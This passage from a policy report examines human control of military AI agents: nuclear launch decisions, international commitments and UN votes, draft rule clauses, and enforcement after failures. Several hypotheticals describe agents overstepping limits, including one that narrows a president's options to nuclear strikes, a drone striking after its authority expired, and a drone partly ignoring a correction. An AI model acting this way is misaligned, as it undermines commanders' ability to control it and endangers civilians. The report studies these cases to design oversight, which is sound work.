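| Authorising use | Order a launch when it judges that the conditions are met | Total, since it replaces the leader | Covers it | Covers it |
| Carrying out the order | Check codes, transmit the order and fire the missiles | None on the choice, but the launch may not match the order | Doesn't cover it | Covers it |
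| Recommending options | Rank the possible responses and show a few | Very high when time is short | Doesn't cover it | Covers it |
| Assessing an attack | Estimate how many missiles are coming, from where and at what | Very high, because the leader has little else to go on | Doesn't cover it | Covers it |
| Planning targets | Match warheads to targets for each option | High, though people can review a peacetime plan | Doesn't cover it | Covers it |
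| Early warning | Sort sensor signals, and raise or suppress alarms | High | Doesn't cover it | Covers it |
| Maintenance | Predict faults, order parts and schedule repairs | Usually low | Doesn't cover it | Covers only launch software and readiness reports |

A narrow ban, covering only the decision to strike, would still let an agent carry out the order. If a president ordered a strike on one base and an agent passed the order directly to the missiles, a person would have made the decision, but no crew could notice that the order named the wrong base or refuse it.

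Warning and assessment are separate jobs that an agent might merge. In September 1983 Soviet satellites supplied a warning, which Petrov judged to be false. If an agent did both jobs, leaders would have no second opinion on its conclusion unless someone could examine the raw signals. An agent that filters out false alarms also determines which signals people don't see. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warn of missed attacks as well as false alarms. They add that fear of missing an attack may push states to automate faster.

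Target planning seems safer when staff have months to review a plan, but they lose that time if an agent revises the plan during a crisis. Su and colleagues list this *adaptive targeting* as one of the three main uses experts discuss for AI in nuclear command, along with warning and decision support. If an enemy moves its mobile launchers, the agent can aim at their new positions within minutes. A leader who chooses a "limited strike on military targets" may then hit a launcher beside a town, a target that was not in the plan the staff reviewed.

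Even maintenance can affect decisions about nuclear use. If an agent wrongly reports that most of a submarine's missiles are unfit, planners may drop the option of waiting and retaliating later from the sea. Ordering spare parts has no such effect, so a ban on all maintenance tasks would rule out some useful automation while adding very little protection.

A broad ban on any AI in warning systems would also exclude software that could prevent a false alarm, and give leaders more time, by recognising sunlight on clouds. A rule against agents acting alone would still allow such software, provided that officers can see the signals it has discarded.

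### A choice among three strikes

In a hypothetical crisis, satellite data indicate five incoming missiles. The president's staff has prepared ten responses. Six are nuclear strikes of increasing size. The other four are to wait for radar confirmation, telephone the other government, send bombers into the air, and attack the launch site with conventional weapons. An agent ranks all ten by the share of the enemy's remaining missiles each would destroy and displays the top three, which are nuclear strikes with 20, 80 and 300 warheads. With eight minutes to decide, the president picks the 20-warhead strike, which she considers restrained because it is the smallest option displayed.

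The ranking had largely settled whether she would use nuclear weapons at all, even though she alone decided and the difference between 20 warheads and 300 is enormous. Waiting destroys no missiles, so it could never have reached the top three. If the agent had ranked the responses by how few people would die if the alarm were false, it would have shown her three non-nuclear options. With the same information about the attack, she could then have picked any of them without starting a nuclear war.

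Removing the bias from the ranking would not be enough. Of the 120 ways to choose three responses from ten, 20 contain only nuclear strikes, so an agent that chose at random would still leave out every non-nuclear response one time in six.

Leaders have always chosen from lists that someone else drew up, and a general could prepare one as narrow as an agent's. But officers can argue about a list for months in peacetime, and the president can ask the general what he left out. If an agent composes the list during a crisis, officers can't debate it beforehand, and the president may not think to ask what is missing. A simple solution is for people to fix the list in advance, always include waiting, and let the agent calculate the consequences of each response without hiding any of them, since a leader can read ten lines in less than a minute.

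### What the promises permit

Governments have used several formulas for human control, which the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects. Three of them differ in important ways:

- "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", from the United States and China in 2024;
- "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, from the United States, Britain and France in 2022;
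- "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", from the US Congress.

The table applies a plain reading of each formula to five cases. No state has confirmed these readings.

| Case | Control over the decision | Control and involvement in all critical actions | Positive human action in execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent picks the three options and a president chooses one | Allowed | Allowed only if a person controls the selection | Allowed |
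| An agent alone concludes that an attack is real and a president responds | Allowed | Allowed only if a person controls the assessment | Allowed |
| A president gives the order and an agent fires without a crew | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A leader orders in advance that an agent launch if it detects nuclear explosions | Arguable | Forbidden | Forbidden, if the human action must come after the explosions |
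| An agent launches unless a person stops it in time | Arguable | Arguable | Forbidden |

The first formula is a narrow ban that leaves some room for interpretation. A government could claim that a leader who switched on an automatic system in peacetime had already made the decision, or that a person with a veto has control. Su and colleagues point out that countries understand human control differently, and that some may equate it with a human on the loop. Under that reading, a launch could go ahead because an officer hesitated to stop it.

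The congressional formula closes this gap, because failing to press a stop button is not a positive action. It also preserves the crew's chance to refuse. But it does not affect the three strikes on the president's screen, because it applies only after she has decided.

The 2022 formula is the closest of the three to a broad ban because only it covers warning, assessment and the choice of options. Its scope depends on which tasks count as "critical". A state could accept that choosing the options is critical but deny that filtering satellite signals is, although an agent can mislead a leader just as badly by filtering signals. "Involvement" is also a weak requirement by itself, since an officer who approves the three options without seeing the other seven is involved. The formula requires control as well, which that officer doesn't have, but an inspector could confirm that an officer was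 present much more easily than that he was in control.

American policy documents also use the phrase "in the loop". The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which set out the Biden administration's nuclear policy, promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 promises one "in all cases" but no longer mentions critical actions. The new promise may be stronger, since officials can't exempt information by deciding it isn't critical, or weaker, since one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it. A US definition quoted by the Arms Control Association doesn't settle this, because it requires a person to select and authorise specific targets, which has no obvious meaning for someone reviewing a radar feed.

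Both documents require a human in the loop to end nuclear use as well as to start it. This requirement protects against an enemy who forges a message calling off an attack, but it could also prevent software from halting a launch after detecting that the order was false. Launching and stopping carry such different risks that they probably need different rules.

### How firm are the commitments?

None of the main commitments is a treaty.

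| Date | Who made it | Formula | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Control and involvement in all critical actions | Working paper for a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT); not binding |
| September 2024 | More than 60 states, including Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States | Same as in 2022 | Summit declaration; not binding |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Control over the decision | Affirmation at a meeting; not binding |
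| Defence act for 2025, section 1638 | US Congress | Positive human action in execution | US law, in the form of a statement of policy |
| May 2026 | United States | Human in the loop for informing and executing | National report to the NPT conference; not binding |

The 2022 joint paper also promised procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do. This promise would have helped the president in the example at least as much as a promise of human control, but later statements have mostly left it out.

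The United States then tried to spread the 2022 formula but met resistance from its allies. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that the United States put the formula into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023. The sentence was dropped before the international launch that November because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". It returned in 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, the declaration of a summit on responsible military AI in South Korea. China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint.

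Section 1638 is the only one of these commitments with the force of law. In it, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action. But a statement of what the government intends is weaker than an explicit prohibition on a named kind of system.

The 2026 conference of NPT members, to which the United States submitted its report, ended without agreement on a final document, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute. The national reports therefore remain separate statements by each government. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, had expired that February.

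Other nuclear-armed states have used different wording. Britain promised in its June 2022 defence AI strategy that, however it uses AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". France referred back to the joint paper in its report to the 2026 conference. China called in a November 2025 white paper for humans to take ultimate responsibility and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, but did not specify which systems are relevant.

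Russia told the same conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", in an unofficial translation. The statement is not limited to the launch decision, but it describes current practice rather than promising anything about the future. In an earlier comment to the United Nations, Russia called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint. It opposed writing phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them.

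India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions regarding nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". In October, another Indian representative told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The later statement is narrower because it covers only the decision to use the weapons. The representative also said using AI in nuclear command raised real questions.

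Pakistan supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse the principle. By endorsing the Blueprint, it also accepted the broader wording on informing and executing those decisions, which India has not accepted. The Arms Control Association lists no comparable statement from Israel or North Korea.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

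The two governments have discussed AI again since the Biden–Xi meeting, but they haven't gone into more detail about nuclear weapons. After President Trump received Xi at the White House in September 2026, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In its account, the Chinese government affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes the similarity to the 2024 nuclear statement, and argues that such voluntary steps can reduce the risk of accidental escalation even though they don't limit either side's AI.

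If an agent broke into a network connected to the other side's nuclear forces, its government could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the intrusion. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of such an incident should quickly reach both leaders. Another expert points out that each government would first have to make its companies report incidents, and that the two sides would have to agree on which ones to report.

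After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions", as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports. He added that AI should not authorise major military operations independently. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

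This understanding covers many more decisions than the 2024 statement, but it requires only human involvement, which is weaker than control. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation. Because the understanding is unwritten and was described on television by one side, it is also weaker evidence of agreement than the 2024 statement, which is still the two countries' clearest joint statement on nuclear weapons. It isn't known whether the dialogue has produced anything on the subject.

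### Why the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against the UN resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly addressed the subject directly for the first time, in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this principle into practice and to affirm that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not legally binding.

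The resolution is broader than the 2024 formula because it applies to whole systems, not just the final decision. But it may require less than the 2022 formula, since a commander could oversee a warning system by reading its monthly error report, without controlling any particular assessment.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the states against as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

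France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given also on behalf of Britain and the United States, raises one objection, that the resolution did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments then repeated their 2022 commitment in full. The United States' separate *Explanation of vote* (2025) does not mention the resolution and refers readers to the joint statement.

This is a weak reason for voting no. The resolution does mention that AI might help verify disarmament, and Australia voted for it despite also wanting more about the opportunities. The three states did not object to human control in principle, since their own formula covers more of the work that informs a decision. RSIS infers that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. That is plausible, particularly because the resolution asks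 them to publish how they maintain control, but the joint explanation doesn't confirm it.

The three may also have had different motives. On the same day, Britain and France neither opposed nor abstained on a more general resolution about military AI, while the United States voted against it. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation feared the general resolution would lead towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. American opposition may therefore have had more to do with the United Nations than with nuclear weapons.

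According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate said that states should not separate nuclear AI from the wider strategic balance, and that nuclear-armed states should lead the discussion. He called the resolution premature, saying that states do not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment would be open to many interpretations.

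He was right about the definitions, as the five cases in the table suggest. But this is a better reason to write definitions than to vote against a text whose stated aims include developing "common understandings". Russia has also used undefined terms itself, such as a "decisive role" for human judgement, and nobody knows what that requires. Its argument for leaving the discussion to nuclear-armed states has some merit because only they know how their systems work, but a nuclear war would also kill people in countries without nuclear weapons.

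RSIS says China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers, although China abstained. Pakistan objected more specifically that the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their forces and what they disclose. The first objection has merit, because an agent that helps conventional forces find mobile nuclear launchers could frighten the state that owns them into using them early.

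### The debate since the vote

The resolution put the subject on the agenda for the General Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, the US delegation told that session's disarmament committee that the United Nations was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence". It is unclear whether the Assembly has voted on a follow-up resolution.

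On 4 December 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control over their nuclear weapons. The treaty's 75 parties have renounced nuclear weapons altogether. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference that issued the call, which does not bind them.

The conference's warning about AI covered command, control and communications, and it also named early-warning systems, which the 2025 resolution did not. The addition matters because, as Su, Wan and colleagues explain, states define nuclear command systems differently. The American definition includes the infrastructure for detecting an attack, while in China the term refers mainly to software for command and control. A government with a narrow definition could comply with the 2025 resolution and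 still let an agent decide, without a human check, whether an attack was under way.

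## How could the four norms be written as rules?

A government can accept a control requirement it dislikes and still avoid complying if the wording is loose enough. The word "critical" may allow this in nuclear promises. The other three norms have the same weakness. "Dependable safe states" is a sensible aim for cyber agents, but a rule has to specify what an officer must do and what an inspector should look for.

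### What a usable rule has to specify

Almost any unit could claim to comply with a rule that says "people must exercise appropriate oversight when AI estimates civilian casualties". A usable version would specify six things.

The first is the *system and function* the rule covers. Naming the function, here counting people in or near a proposed target, works better than naming a product that does many jobs. It also avoids labels such as "autonomous weapon", which nobody can agree how to define, according to Just Security. The second is the *human act*. An analyst might have to make her own count, not just "oversee" the agent's. She also needs *information and time*, perhaps original images no more than ten minutes old and five minutes to examine them. The *evidence of compliance* could be a log that shows when she opened the images and what she counted, and that the agent cannot alter. Any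 *exception*, for example when troops are under fire, should name the officer who may invoke it. Finally, the rule needs a *consequence of breach*. The commander might lose the right to rely on the count, and the unit might have to stop using the agent until someone finds the cause.

Leaving out one element can make the others useless. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action "as needed". The definition doesn't specify who must have this ability or how quickly they must be able to act, so a commander who could correct a drone only an hour after a strike might meet the requirement.

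The type of document matters too. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office told KJZZ that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which its projects don't always follow, are in a memo rather than a "department instruction".

### Outcome, procedure or number

Suppose the aim is for an agent to stop when a person orders it to. An *outcome rule* would require the agent to stop before it does further harm. Engineers could choose how to achieve this, and the rule would still apply as technology changed, but a commander might discover a breach only after the harm had occurred.

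A *procedural rule* would require the operator to test the stop order before each mission and record the result. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a real example, in effect since 8 September 2026, under which a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software. Developers must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. An inspector can easily check such records, but they won't show whether the reviewer understood the code.

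A *numerical threshold* could require the agent to stop within five seconds in at least 99% of cases. This is precise, but testers would need 299 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the agent meets the standard, and they would have to start again after replacing the model. A threshold also permits some failure. Sahoo would certify an agent that makes at least 90% of the change ordered in a large correction and 60% in a moderate one. In the river-crossing scenario, the drone that ignored its commander would have met the 60% standard by moving 60% of its sensor time off the false target and keeping the other 40% on it.

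Thresholds are best for things a force can measure often, such as stopping times and the age of information. Procedures are better for intelligence, where nobody may know for months whether an assessment was right. In nuclear decisions, an outcome rule would take effect only after a launch, and no one could run enough tests to support a threshold. That leaves procedures for the tasks around the decision and a ban on delegating the decision itself. Outcome rules are still useful as a backstop. For example, a unit that hit an ambulance should have to stop and find out why, even if it followed every procedure.

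### The American framework of 2024

The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (October 2024) had already set different controls for different uses of AI. It banned some uses, set conditions for others and required extra safeguards for those it classed as "high-impact". Its provisions correspond closely to the four domains.

| Domain | Requirement | Weakness in the wording |
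|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A clear warning on any report based solely on AI output | A token human edit might mean that the report no longer needs the warning |
| Conventional | Rigorous testing, and oversight by the trained staff responsible, before AI estimates casualties or looks for noncombatants ahead of a strike | No minimum time or information for those staff |
| Cyber | Risk assessment, realistic testing and other safeguards for malicious software that lets AI spread it, or rewrite its code, without human oversight | Officials could waive a safeguard for up to a year and then renew the waiver |
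| Nuclear | A human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | No definition of "critical" |

The framework required agencies to label AI-only intelligence reports and to apply the high-impact safeguards if AI was the sole means of producing finished analysis. These safeguards included independent evaluation where practicable and training against overreliance on AI. The framework left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. That directive excludes cyber capabilities, which the framework's own cyber provision partly covered.

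Waivers covered only the safeguards, so officials could not waive the nuclear rule. But the framework prohibited agencies only from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do the things on its list. An agency that automated a warning centre could say that its purpose was speed and that the loss of human control was a side effect. A rule that prohibited the result regardless of purpose would be harder to avoid.

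The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 rescinded National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25), the Biden order under which officials wrote the framework, along with its "associated guidance". The memorandum does not name the framework, but that phrase almost certainly includes it, because the framework was written to fulfill a section of NSM-25. Some agencies may still have internal rules based on the framework, because the memorandum requires them to update their policies after new guidance arrives. That guidance, a governance policy for AI in national security systems, was due by 3 September, as was a classified annex. It is unclear whether officials have issued either. The public part of the memorandum has no clause on nuclear weapons, but the separate American commitments on nuclear use don't depend on the framework.

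Opinions differ on how much this changed. EPIC, a US privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new text gives agencies little information on how to protect rights. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change", since both administrations made commanders accountable for AI (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). He is right about the principles, but an analyst deciding whether to label a report needs a specific instruction, which the public text no longer gives. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, wants Congress to put the main elements of the new policy into law. The framework's history supports this proposal, since a new president ended it with one sentence after 19 months.

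### What other governments have endorsed

The framework also required the US military to follow the nonbinding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States announced with other governments in November 2023. The declaration varies control mainly by how serious an application's consequences could be, and it calls for senior oversight of high-consequence applications. It also calls for military AI to have well-defined uses and safeguards such as the ability to switch a system off. It leaves each state to decide which applications are high-consequence, although it would have been a good place to set rules for each domain.

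A parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced three non-binding texts. More than 50 states endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS (2026). The third text, Pathways to Action, followed at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 and is meant to put the earlier principles into practice.

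The REAIM (2026) text comes closest to endorsing different rules for different uses. Under it, the degree of human involvement should depend on the operational context, the function, the technology, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. States should also link each system to the defined uses they have tested it for, and keep audit trails. An agent tested for sorting supply requests would need new tests before it could sort targets. But the text doesn't specify how much human involvement any function needs, and unlike the Blueprint, it doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

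It also has less support. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 states at the summit signed at first. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsers, including Britain, France, Pakistan and Ukraine. It is the first of the three texts that neither the United States nor China has endorsed. The 45 states can still develop and test shared wording, but they can't set the terms for the two countries whose agents probably matter most.

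### Four clauses and their hard cases

The following clauses are illustrations. No government has proposed them, and each would need more detail before a force could adopt it.

For example, a rule for intelligence analysis could read: "No one may use an agent's assessment to justify an attack until an analyst has recorded an independent estimate and checked the original sources of the evidence. Any disagreement must accompany the assessment."

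Suppose an agent concludes that a rocket launcher will fire on a town in six minutes, but tracing the sources for that conclusion would take an hour. The clause prohibits an attack based on the conclusion, so people in the town may die. If live video clearly shows the launcher, the commander can act on what she sees, so the clause should allow an urgent attack based on direct observation of a military object. It should not allow an urgent attack on a warehouse, because she can't see from the air whether it is a command post.

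A rule for conventional operations could read, "An agent may select targets or direct weapons only within limits that a commander has set on target type, area and number of engagements. The commander must assess which civilians are present before setting the limits. The agent's authority ends when that assessment expires. Software outside the agent must enforce the limits."

The words "select targets" extend the clause to agents that only nominate targets for a person to approve. A commander could still follow the procedure without controlling much, for example by assessing 100 kilometres of front line, writing that no civilians remain, and setting the assessment to expire in 30 days. A maximum period would prevent this, perhaps an hour near a town and a day on an empty stretch of sea, with a more senior officer's approval for anything longer. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, but without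 one the clause depends on the good faith of the person it restricts.

Before an agent enters a foreign network in a cyber operation, for example, a commander must approve which machines it may affect, what effects it may cause, how many copies of itself it may make and when it must stop. The agent must leave alone any machine it cannot match to the approved list.

A target with no fixed identity is hard to list. A radar's control program may run on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a data centre) that engineers replace every night under a new name. If the list gives yesterday's name, the agent has to stop, but listing the whole data centre may include a clinic's records. Planners could instead identify the target by a feature that ordinary code can check, such as the presence of the radar's control program. Stuxnet's designers limited its sabotage in a similar way, and this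 was the restriction that worked.

> In nuclear decisions, for example, no agent may order or carry out the use of nuclear weapons, or transmit an order to use them. Before a leader receives an agent's output as a reason for or against using nuclear weapons, a trained person must check it against the original information. No agent may remove an option from the leader's list of possible responses.

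In a crisis, a government's AI agent might translate the opposing leader's televised speech and turn an ambiguous phrase into a threat to strike that night. The translation program belongs to the foreign ministry, so a rule that covered only nuclear command systems would not apply to it. This clause requires a linguist to listen to the original phrase, which might take a minute. The words "as a reason" keep the clause from covering every weather forecast and news summary the government's own leader reads that day. But they are open to interpretation, so an aide who wanted to avoid the check could present the translation as background.

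The clauses also need evidence, exceptions and an immediate consequence when someone breaks them.

| Domain | Evidence | Exception | Immediate consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Time-stamped estimates and source records | Urgent attack on a military object under direct observation | Staff withdraw the assessment and warn everyone who received it |
| Conventional | Log of the limits and of every target selected | Supervised interception of incoming missiles | The agent loses authority to select targets until a review |
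| Cyber | List of machines entered and changes made | A named commander may extend the end time | Operators revoke the agent's access where they can and preserve the records |
| Nuclear | Original data, and records of who checked what | None | Staff tell the leader that the advice is unchecked and disconnect the agent |

### When one agent serves several domains

The clauses depend on someone being able to tell which one applies. Governments are making that harder by sharing AI between uses. Two US administrations supported such sharing, although they disagreed about restrictions. In NSM-25, the White House expected a "shared, multi-purpose AI capability" to replace many separate tools. Under the 2026 replacement for NSM-25, agencies must make AI available for several missions where possible and start exchanging data and models within 120 days.

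The most serious overlap is between conventional and nuclear command. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) aims to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services, using AI to help organise and analyse the information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. This doesn't mean that an agent will assess nuclear warnings, but a conventional agent's errors could reach nuclear commanders. Suppose an agent that combines radar data for a conventional commander counts one missile twice because two radars detected it. An air-defence crew may waste an interceptor as a result, and if the same picture reaches a nuclear headquarters, the attack will look twice as large as it is.

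Intelligence can also be used for targeting without any change to the software. For a study of supply routes, an agent might list vehicles that visited a fuel depot. Two days later, a targeting officer might import the list, which includes the vehicles of drivers who only delivered bread. Such reuse may become faster. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine calls for ethical guidelines for these systems but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

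In the third case, a cyber agent disables an enemy radar for one night. The radar also feeds the enemy's nuclear warning centre. Officers there lose part of their coverage and may fear that an attack is coming. No agent has decided anything about nuclear weapons, so the nuclear clause doesn't apply, even though the operation could start a nuclear crisis.

An agent that serves more than one domain would have to meet every clause that applies to it. Applying only the strictest rule would not be enough, because the rules differ in kind as well as strictness. For example, an agent could satisfy the nuclear clause because a person checks its output, but still have no expiry date or limit on copies. On a network like JADC2, where almost everything connects to everything else, requiring agents to meet every applicable clause could bring a spare-parts agent under the nuclear clause, and staff with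 thousands of trivial outputs to check would soon check them badly.

Another approach is to *classify by possible effect*. The 2024 framework did this when it used a test of whether AI output was a principal basis for a risky decision, and it applied its rules to a system's AI functions instead of the whole system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) suggests recognising lower-risk nuclear uses by features such as minimal consequences, time for human review, and the ability to be isolated if they fail. A spare-parts agent would usually meet these criteria, but a radar agent would not. The weakness of this approach is that reviewers have to foresee the effects. If they have a 95% chance of spotting each important connection and a network has 40 of them, the chance of spotting them all is 13%, assuming the errors are independent. Reviewers who want the project to go ahead may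 do worse.

*Technical separation* depends less on foresight. Nuclear warning could have its own computers, models and data, and conclusions from outside agents could not enter automatically. Engineers can inspect such a barrier, but it would slow the sharing of useful warnings and conflict with the purpose of JADC2. The agents on each side would also need different models. Two isolated agents with the same model could make the same mistake, and an officer could take their agreement as confirmation.

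| Case | Strictest rule | Classification by effect | Technical separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional picture reaches nuclear command | Covers the error, but also thousands of harmless functions | Works if reviewers know where the data go | Works best, at some cost in speed |
| Intelligence list becomes a target list | Protects the drivers but slows all analysis | Works if someone repeats the classification when the list changes hands | Fails if an officer copies the list across |
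| Cyber agent disables a radar used for nuclear warning | Misses it, since the agent serves no nuclear function | Works if planners know what the radar does | Doesn't help, because the enemy designed the network |

Separation makes most sense for nuclear warning and command, where overlooking a connection could be catastrophic and there are fairly few systems. Raw sensor data could still cross the barrier, so that nuclear officers could use it without relying on an agent's conclusions. For everything else, classification by effect is more practical, provided that outputs are reclassified whenever they get a new use. The fuel-depot list could be tagged as not reviewed for targeting, and the targeting software could block access to it until an analyst had met the intelligence clause for each vehicle.

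When planners cannot find out what a foreign radar does, they should assume that it serves nuclear warning and refer the decision to disable it to a political leader who has heard how the other side might interpret the loss. This would delay some operations and rule out others, including a few against radars that had no nuclear role.

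## How could the rules be enforced?

A limit on what an agent may do is of little use unless someone notices when the agent exceeds it and has the power to respond. A state can enforce limits on its own forces by reading logs, questioning crews and withholding funding. Other governments can rarely do any of this, so they rely on weaker evidence.

### A strike three minutes too late

Suppose the commander at the bridge gives her six drones 40 minutes to attack rocket launchers. In the 43rd minute, one drone destroys a lorry carrying irrigation pipes and kills the driver. The software that should have ended the agent's authority had restarted its clock when the drone briefly lost its radio link. An update two days earlier had introduced the fault.

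Three checks could have prevented the death. *Acquisition tests* should have covered lost links, and testers should have repeated them after the update. In a *legal review*, lawyers decide whether forces could use a new weapon lawfully. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to do this under Article 36, and the United States, which is not a party, reviews weapons under its own policy. But lawyers depend on the testers' results, and they usually review a weapon before it enters service rather than after each update. Finally, through *command discipline*, the commander could have checked that the installed version had passed its tests.

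After the strike, several people could discover part of what went wrong.

| Who | What they could find | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's headquarters | The log shows a release three minutes after authority ended | Ground the drones and open an inquiry |
| Military investigators | The crew did or did not know about the fault | Recommend a reprimand, dismissal or court-martial |
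| The test office | Nobody repeated the lost-link test | Recommend that the weapon leave service |
| The procurement agency | The supplier delivered a faulty clock | Withhold payment and demand a repair |
| An independent auditor | Other units fly the same version | Publish the finding, but not punish anyone |
| The legislature | Earlier reports described the same fault | Hold hearings and cut funds |

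Ordinary software could flag the late release within seconds by comparing two times in the log. The alert should also go to someone outside the unit, because the unit has a reason to explain it away. Without a reliable log, villagers or journalists may be the first to discover the breach.

That happened after a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which did not involve an AI agent. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the strike was a mistake on 17 September, a week after *The New York Times* used security-camera footage and interviews to reconstruct the targeted driver's day. The Air Force's inspector general found errors but no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

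An agent would make punishment harder still. The commander, the testers and the supplier could all truthfully defend themselves: she set a 40-minute limit, they approved an earlier version, and nobody asked the supplier for a lost-link test. Prosecutors would struggle to show that any of them meant to harm the driver or knowingly took the risk. If a rule required the commander to confirm the installed version before each mission, it would be easier to prove that she had broken it. Under US military law, failing to obey a lawful regulation is an offence in itself.

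Reports of near misses could prevent more deaths than punishment would. Suppose a fault restarts the clock on one flight in 200, and one in 20 of those flights kills someone. Every 4,000 flights would then bring, on average, one fatal failure and 19 harmless ones. A force that collects reports only after deaths would probably learn of the fault much later than one that also collects reports of harmless failures.

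### The American defence bills for 2027

Congress was considering several of these checks in December 2026. The bills for 2027 would go further than the 2026 defence act, which, according to the Institute for Law & AI, ordered the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the AI models it uses.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 10 June by 18 votes to 9 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would put into law the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires. People would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's operational test office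 would check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, and a central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses.

The bill would also prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This statutory prohibition would be firmer than the existing statement of policy in section 1638. It would still be narrow, and the committee did not adopt Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

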